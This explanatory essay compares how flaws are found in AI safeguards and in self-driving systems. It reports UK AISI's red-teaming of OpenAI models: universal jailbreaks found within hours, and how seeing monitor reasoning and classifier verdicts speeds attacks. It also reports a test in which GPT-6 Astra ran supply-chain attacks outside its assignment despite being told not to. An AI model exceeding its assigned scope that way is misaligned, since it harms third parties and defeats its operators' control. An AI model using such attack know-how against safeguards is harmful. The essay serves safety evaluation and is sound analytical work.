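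UK AISI's work took longer. In May 2025 it began looking for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and it continued until both products were out. OpenAI gave it much more than a customer would get:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of the models without some of their guardrails
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
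- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- tests with some protections switched off, including account bans

The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's code, corrected how it enforced its rules and trained some classifiers further. It also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitors were improving.

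Some of the flaws were configuration mistakes that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Better classifiers do not help if the content never reaches them, so testing the whole product was particularly useful here.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks late in testing, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. If account bans had been switched on, an ordinary attacker would probably have lost access before finishing a jailbreak, though one with a supply of fresh accounts could have kept going for longer.

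### GPT-5.5: a fix that UK AISI could not verify

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. When UK AISI tested the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, an expert team developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the jailbreak the same way, based on UK AISI's account.

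OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

The system card also states that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from OpenAI's external red-teaming campaigns. But the card describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's test, so this result doesn't show whether UK AISI's jailbreak still worked on launch day. Although the fix may have worked, OpenAI released the model without confirmation from UK AISI, which had just defeated the safeguards on every request. I think OpenAI should have given the institute a working version to test first, since an expert could have repeated a known attack fairly quickly.

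### GPT-5.6: universal jailbreaks in every round

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used far more computing in its own search for universal jailbreaks. The search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI used several automated methods and tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks.

The benchmark measured whether an attacker could get useful work out of the model over hundreds of tool calls, which is a stricter test than getting one forbidden answer. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With blocking on, the attacker succeeded in 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI added more protections, the rate fell to 0%, but OpenAI reports that result only for this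 one attack.

Four private red-teaming organisations worked for more than a month from 3 June 2026. They could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and, immediately after each attempt, how the classifiers had labelled it. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before it published the system card on 9 July.

UK AISI had similar access and also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's rules. Over several rounds, it reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked them again. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. Some worked throughout long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. UK AISI often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact.

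These findings weaken OpenAI's argument that its monitors would probably interrupt a long cyberattack at some point. UK AISI showed that one technique could get the model through a long series of exchanges.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. The institute still expected more testing to find similar ones. This was reasonable, since testers had found a way around the previous fixes in each new round. OpenAI promised further testing with UK AISI, but the system card does not report that the institute confirmed the last fixes.

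### Why FAR.AI did not find them

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, which is consistent with UK AISI's results because the two organisations searched differently. FAR.AI tested fixed combinations of mostly public techniques, while UK AISI's experts could study why an attempt had failed and design the next one accordingly, inventing new techniques if necessary.

They also got much better feedback. Someone guessing an eight-letter password may need more than 200 billion tries if they learn only whether the whole guess is right, but at most 208, or 26 for each position, if they learn which letters are right. Seeing a monitor's reasoning and a classifier's verdict can also save a tester a lot of work, though OpenAI's monitors give less exact clues than in this example.

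UK AISI and FAR.AI may also have tested different safeguards. UK AISI tested in rounds while OpenAI was still fixing flaws, and FAR.AI presumably tested a version that already blocked the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported before launch. Their thresholds may have differed too. FAR.AI's was 75%, but OpenAI's system card gives no equivalent for UK AISI's findings.

FAR.AI's estimate that a random search would cost more than $14,200 applies only to its own method. At $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's work costs $1,200, so a skilled attacker could find a jailbreak for less. An outsider without UK AISI's inside information would probably need longer. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists people who try known tricks, but it is weak evidence of how well the model resists patient specialists.

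### GPT-6 Astra: old jailbreaks and new variants

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI was retesting the model against all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, a practice software engineers call regression testing. The company also has a team available around the clock to investigate new reports.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also tried systematic variations on established attacks, and none produced a successful exploit. Testing variations as well gives better evidence than retesting the original attacks alone. However, this measure might miss a jailbreak that helped an attacker with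 part of an exploit.

OpenAI searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. It added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it published the card. It estimates that one part of the search used 200,000 hours of computing. The estimate covers only computing by the model under attack, so it does not show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

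Without the surrounding classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI did take the useful precaution of drawing half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to create training data.

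A retest should also check whether a fix has made the product less useful. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Better protection may justify this increase, but it is a large one for biologists with legitimate questions.

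Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks of Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a technique to get past the rules and preserve the model's abilities. The improvement is harder to judge because the card's chapter on jailbreak testing does not mention a round by UK AISI, which had broken the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

UK AISI did test Astra for another purpose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the institute's simulations, which tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, so the result does not measure how well the released product's safeguards work.

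The same applies to the institute's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, but that it lacked the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. Both tests suggest that a successful jailbreak would now help an attacker more than before, which makes independent retests of the safeguards more important.

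### The rounds with Anthropic

Anthropic has also worked with both institutes. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the institutes tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. They found prompt injections, universal jailbreaks and ways to hide harmful requests in ciphers or other disguises. They also used automation to improve their attacks.

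In response, Anthropic made specific improvements to its filters and changed the system's architecture. An architectural change, such as the exchange classifier, can also protect against attacks other than the one reported.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI also measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak to the first system and more than seven hours for the second. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, gives two further comparisons:

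| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| The same model, other harmful content and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the first difference as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". UK AISI's report does not name the systems or say they came from the same developer, although that wording suggests one product and its successor. Recent models from different developers can differ tenfold, so some of the 40-fold difference could reflect differences between companies rather than change over time.

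The two times also measure different kinds of work. The 10-minute attack was already public, so the expert only had to find and apply it, while the seven-hour attack was new. If someone published the new attack and the developer had not yet blocked it, the next attacker might need only minutes. The time needed for a jailbreak can therefore fall without any change to the system.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. The time experts need to make a model comply depends on their skill, their tools and the access they get. It doesn't show whether the model's answers are correct or whether a beginner could use them. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

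The six hours for GPT-5.5 came from a test concerning cyberattacks, while the seven hours came from one concerning biological misuse, where developers have often put their strongest protections. The two times aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that progress has stopped.

The comparison of the two systems shows that developers can make jailbreaking much harder for experts. UK AISI attributes the progress mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, such as additional monitors and faster repair of known jailbreaks. In a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

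By the time of the report, UK AISI had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Davies adds that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences improve, so safeguards may have improved even if a jailbreak takes as long to find as it did a year earlier.

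## How flaws in self-driving systems are found

UK AISI's experts could attack OpenAI's safeguards repeatedly because a safeguard that fails in a test hurts nobody. A self-driving car that fails in front of a real child might kill the child, so developers look for flaws with supervised drives, test tracks, recordings and simulations. Each method misses some flaws, and some are found only when the cars are carrying passengers and a police officer or passer-by notices something wrong.

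### Test drives and the 275 million miles

On a test drive, the software drives on public roads while a trained person sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The car meets situations that no engineer would have thought of. But the driver has to step in before anything bad happens, so nobody finds out whether the car would have braked by itself half a second later. Engineers can reconstruct the moment in simulation, but the answer is only as reliable as the simulation.

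Test drivers don't prevent every crash. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) lists four crashes in September 2026 involving prototypes of Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi that had steering wheels and test drivers. One prototype was travelling at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia when it collided with another car. Cybercabs in Tesla's robotaxi service also had four crashes, all at 5 mph or less, because Tesla keeps that service to slow streets and parking lots. A company can use test drives to try the software in faster traffic before letting it drive there without a test driver.

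They are a poor way to prove that a car is safe, however, because fatal crashes are rare. The research organisation RAND started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers needs this many miles without a death:

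3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure, 275 million miles, from RAND's own calculation. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that the estimate relies on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which RAND calculated with a different formula.

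Injuries are more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles in RAND's figures, so by the same rule about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Companies with large fleets can therefore say more about injuries than about deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, claims 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. That is a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, its figures imply about three instead of 58, which is encouraging but leaves more room for chance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026).

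An engineer can't tell from such a percentage what to repair. It also describes the software that drove those miles, which the company may have updated several times since. Most miles are uneventful. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles, a fleet will meet it about 275 times in 275 million miles. A simulator can run it 275 times in an afternoon, and again after the next update. Developers therefore concentrate on scenarios they expect to be difficult, and the hard part is choosing which ones to run.

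### Staged scenes and replayed drives

On a closed course, engineers can stage a scene with the real car, such as a dummy pedestrian being pulled out from behind a parked van, and repeat it at another speed, in the dark or on a wet surface. This tests the sensors, software and brakes together, and if the car fails to stop, it hits a dummy instead of a person. But each run takes time to set up, and a dummy on a rail does not hesitate or wave the car on as a person might. As with any fixed test, the engineers also have to think of the scene first.

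Engineers replay stored sensor data from real drives through a new version of the software to see whether it would now act differently, much as OpenAI reran old jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra. They can also change the recording, for example by making the car in front brake harder or adding a cyclist.

In a replay, the other road users can't react to the car. If the new software brakes earlier than the car did in the original drive, the van behind keeps to its recorded path and may drive straight through the car. Engineers can give the van a simple driving program so that it brakes too, but they then depend on that program to behave like a real driver.

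### Searching a simulation for the likeliest crash

A program can also search a simulation for difficult scenes automatically. Most random trials are wasted because crashes are rare in realistic simulated traffic, as they are on real roads. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) instead trained a program to search for the most likely sequence of events leading to a crash. They adapted the method from tests of a system that prevents aircraft collisions.

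Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing on an empty two-lane road, at up to 25 mph. The car's software treats the nearest pedestrian in the road like a vehicle in front and keeps a safe distance, so it normally stops. It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. The researchers knew that this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it. The search works like this:

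1. The simulator puts the car and the pedestrian in their starting positions.
2. The search program chooses how the pedestrian speeds up, slows down or turns in the next moment. It also chooses how wrong the car's sensors are about the pedestrian's position and speed.
3. The car's software receives these measurements, smooths them and decides whether to brake.
4. The simulator moves the car and the pedestrian, then reports whether they have collided and how unusual the search program's choices were.
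5. The run continues in this way until there is a collision or the time is up.
6. The search program receives a score for the run, adjusts its choices and starts again.

A run without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. The distance penalty steers early attempts towards the car. A run also loses log(1 + M) points at each moment before a collision, where M measures how far the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors are from what the researchers consider normal. If the pedestrian walks straight on at the same speed and the sensors are accurate, M is zero and the run loses nothing for that moment. The program therefore gets its best score from a crash with as little unusual movement and sensor error as possible.

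Koren and colleagues tried two search methods. One was a tree search, which explores branching sequences of choices as a chess program does, and the other was a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. A score closer to zero means a likelier crash:

| Starting positions | Tree search | Neural network | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres from the middle of the lane | −131 | −62 | Pedestrian |
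| One pedestrian, 4 metres from the middle of the lane | −38 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | −161 | −52 | Pedestrian |

The neural network found more probable crashes than the tree search in all three cases. Part of the difference arose because the tree search could not reduce the sensor errors to exactly zero. The researchers also write that the network consistently needed less than 1% as many simulation steps, but by their own numbers it needed 800,000 steps in the second case and the tree search 1.85 million. They had also multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to represent the repeated runs they thought necessary for a reliable result.

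Only the second case is useful to a designer. The pedestrian walked on towards the road, and the car detected them too late because it had been ignoring everything beyond the kerb. To fix this, the software should track people who are approaching the crossing. In the other two cases, a pedestrian turned towards the car and more or less walked into it. The search found these two crashes because the researchers rewarded any collision. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-Red, which could "win" with attacks that no real attacker could carry out. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of blame in traffic.

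Later work dealt with some of the weaknesses. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, changed the neural-network version so that it no longer needed information from inside the simulator and one search could cover many starting positions. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tended to return unavoidable crashes and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider range of failures.

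The "likeliest" crash is only the likeliest under the simulation's assumptions. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course, whether or not they have seen the car, but acknowledge that real behaviour may depend on attention and on where the vehicle is. A search also can't show how the car handles flooded roads or police officers directing traffic if the simulator doesn't include them.

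### Altered road signs

The closest equivalent to a jailbreak in self-driving is an attack on perception, in which someone changes what the car's sensors pick up so that the software misreads the scene. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers looked like ordinary graffiti to passers-by, but the researchers had computed the pattern so that a neural network would mistake the sign for a different one, such as a 45 mph speed limit sign, from many distances and angles.

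The network misread the sign as the researchers intended in 100% of the pictures taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Stickers worked against a second network in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames. But the researchers had built both networks and used full knowledge of how they worked, and one of the two misread about 9% of the ordinary signs in its test set.

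The networks' task was also easier than a car's, because they received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car first has to find the sign in a whole street scene, using a detector. A rebuttal from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported the result stated in its title. Eykholt and colleagues answered that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and that they had since extended their method to one detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign. The sticker is harder to notice there, but the attacker needs access to the car.

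*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial systems. The test found that many of these systems, once they recognise a sign, keep the result until the car has passed the sign's position. The early experiments also left out this property. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker has to fool it at every moment when it could recognise the sign.

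Suppose a sticker hides the sign in a single frame 84.8% of the time, the drive-by figure, and the system checks ten independent frames. The sticker then works in all ten only 0.848^10, or about 19%, of the time. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so the real chance may be higher, but the single-frame figure still overstates the danger. Memory presumably helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one false detection may be enough.

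Even a successful attack on sign recognition may not make a driverless car run a stop sign, because the car may have a map of stop signs and still has to watch for crossing traffic. These experiments tested only sign recognition, so they establish a weakness in one component. The attack is also harder to spread than a published jailbreak, because a sticker affects only one junction, and only until somebody replaces the sign.

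### What companies must report

Crashes on public roads can reveal flaws in self-driving systems. Since 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required the companies it names, currently 106, to report crashes under a standing order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact or during the crash, so handing over control just before the impact doesn't exempt a crash from being reported.

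| Deadline | Crashes involving an automated driving system |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with likely damage above $1,000, and those with less damage if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |

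The order defines a crash broadly. If a driverless taxi brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a lamp post, the taxi counts as involved even though it touched nothing. The company must also report crashes it has only heard about, so a local news story can start the five-day reporting period before the company has checked whether the story is true. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

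Before the order, NHTSA received regular reports only four times a year. These did not identify cars with automated driving, and they covered crashes only if somebody had claimed a defect. The agency now expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems, covering small mishaps as well as serious crashes. In one, Tesla reported that a Cybercab drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking lot, crossed the pavement and dropped off a kerb at up to 3 mph. Nobody was hurt, but an engineer would want to know why the car took that route.

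The 2025 amendment loosened the reporting rules. It dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, and NHTSA says its own follow-up often started several days later anyway. Companies no longer have to report a minor bump if another vehicle hit theirs and the damage is below $1,000. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person stays responsible. Crashes involving these systems no longer have to be reported just because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and argued that regulators need more data about such systems.

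How a company classifies a prototype therefore affects what it must report. The four Cybercabs with test drivers appear in NHTSA's driver-assistance data. But the order treats a prototype of a future driverless system as an automated driving system, even with a safety driver on board, so the line between the two categories isn't obvious.

Outsiders can read the reports on NHTSA's website, but a company may ask to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. These are among the most useful parts for finding a flaw. Tesla withheld the written accounts of all four test-driver crashes.

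In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged after considering 14 comments, many of which asked it to require more. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency won't require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. It won't require total miles driven either, since it regards the order as an early warning, not a way to compare companies. Tesla's robotaxis had 43 reports by the autumn, but without the mileage this number can't show whether they crash more often than other companies' vehicles. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

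### What police, cameras and the public add

These reports leave out dangerous driving that doesn't result in a crash. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, the school district listed 19 incidents and complained to the company. Topka (2025) noted this in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, when she asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a fix.

The same gap affects emergencies, where a car that holds up an ambulance for three minutes can do serious harm without a collision. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The head of NHTSA said companies must deal with the problem quickly,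 according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

NHTSA therefore also reads police reports, news stories and complaints from the public, partly to check that companies are reporting the crashes they should. These sources depend on someone seeing the incident. A firefighter will remember a self-driving taxi that stopped in front of the fire engine, but if a car misjudges an empty junction at night, the only record may be from its own cameras. Those recordings can be very detailed, which helps investigators once they know what to ask for. Until then, only the company has them, so it has to notice the mistake itself.

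Findings from the road may eventually become tests that cars must pass. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first American performance standards for automated vehicles. The opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that those standards should cover exceptional situations as well as normal driving. A company would have to show, for example, what its car does when a police officer waves it through a red light, and what a remote operator may tell the car to do when it gets stuck.

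## Self-driving recalls and whether the fixes worked

A company that finds a safety defect in its driving software can send a corrected version to every car within days. US law also requires it to tell NHTSA what went wrong, and the public record lets outsiders examine later whether the fix worked. Waymo's recall over school buses is a well-documented example. The company updated its whole fleet in November 2025, yet most of the violations NHTSA has counted happened after the update.

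### How a software recall works

Sometimes the company finds the defect itself. In other cases, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation, which can start from a single news story. The office can demand documents, video and test results, and a company that does not answer fully risks the same daily fines as one that fails to report a crash.

In a recall report, the company tells NHTSA how many vehicles the recall covers, what the defect is, why it is dangerous, how the company learned of it and what the remedy is. Owners normally get a letter and a free repair. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it can install an update without sending owner letters.

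NHTSA does not have to approve the new software before a company installs it. Waymo had finished updating its cars 23 days before it filed the school-bus recall. The agency can later open a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, which can lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

This procedure does not suit software that changes every few weeks very well. Waymo's recall covered the versions from 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, and the cars may be running a much later release by the time anyone asks whether the November one worked. Waymo has said it would welcome further talks about how recalls should work for such software, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

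### From one video to 19 violations

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off.

In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident, which took place on 22 September. The car, with nobody inside to supervise it, came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

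NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It had only this one report, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

The news from Georgia prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own recordings. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo's cars, the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But every Austin school bus has cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide whether to cite the vehicle's owner.

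By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove past the bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. It also complained that five of the violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured it that the problem had been dealt with, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

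### What Waymo fixed

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has long included features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. They caused no known trouble of this kind until the release of 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September. A car could then make the following mistake:

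1. It stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus.
2. It wrongly concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. It drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The fault came from combining better predictions, which should make a car safer, with getting out of the way of a bus, which is usually sensible. Engineers could easily have missed it if they tested the new predictions without also staging a long wait behind a school bus.

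Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and the company installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November. The update made the cars prioritize staying stopped for school buses over keeping out of other vehicles' way, and included other improvements to how the cars behave around them.

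The slow rollout may explain some of the five violations that angered the district. Waymo had only started installing the update when it wrote its letter, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software. The district could reasonably have expected Waymo to tell it this.

On 24 November Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo planned to file a recall for its fix. The company's safety board decided to do so on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It called the recall voluntary, and no regulator had ordered it, but NHTSA had asked about it before the board decided.

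Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The company would not suspend its service during school travel hours.

### The violations after the update

Austin had issued its twentieth citation by 1 December. It recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

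The dates suggest that Waymo had corrected only one of several causes. The company linked 12 citations to the defect in its recall, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin's count began in August, before most cars had the faulty release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations between May 2025 and late January. Waymo and the districts may have attributed some incidents differently, but a release from August cannot have caused earlier violations.

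Waymo also worked with the Austin district on staged tests with seven of the district's buses, which the company said were meant to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests that Waymo was also looking at how well its cars recognise a bus's signals. That is a different problem from the one in the recall filing, because a car that doesn't notice the flashing lights will not wait even if its rules give waiting a high priority.

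The violation of 12 January had yet another cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) contains the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but cannot order a recall. An empty Waymo car approached a bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street, a two-way street with several lanes. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

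The car then sent a question to the remote assistance staff who advise Waymo's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus, which still had its stop arms out. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed.

This time the software correctly stopped, but a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The November update had changed how the car balances waiting against keeping out of the way, so it would not have prevented this error. Waymo could train its agents better or show them clearer pictures. It could also make the car wait whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent says. But a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one might then block the road for a long time.

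In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already told Waymo to explain what its remote assistance agents do when a car meets a stopped school bus, and how the car or the agent decides that the car may proceed.

### The recall query of November 2026

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and later added an incident in Austin on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

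On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its original inquiry. It had found that most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The agency now wants to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

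Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents as confidential, so the size of that majority is not public. The filing lists eight citations from Austin, but they are only part of the total.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The company presumably changed its software or remote assistance again after the recall, but it did not describe or date the changes in its statement.

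### Why a count cannot settle the question

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the fix may still have helped, because Waymo's cars have probably met far more school buses since the update than in the two months before it. The faulty release was in general use for only about those two months, while NHTSA's query came almost a year after the update. Waymo's fleet was also growing. The company counted 3,067 vehicles in its December recall and 3,791 in another recall the following May.

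To judge the fix, we need the number of violations divided by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars met 10,000 stopped buses before an update and illegally passed 20 of them. After the update they passed 50 more. Those 50 violations could mean very different things:

| Period | Stopped buses met | Violations | Violations per 1,000 buses |
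|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| After, if the cars met 100,000 buses | 100,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| After, if they met 25,000 | 25,000 | 50 | 2 |
| After, if they met 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5 |

In all three versions, 50 of the 70 violations (71%) came after the update, but the cars became four times safer in one, stayed equally safe in another and became two and a half times less safe in the third.

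Waymo has said that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. The public can't work out the rate from this, because "thousands" is too vague and the statement gives no count for the period before the update. NHTSA may be able to, because its December letter told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus.

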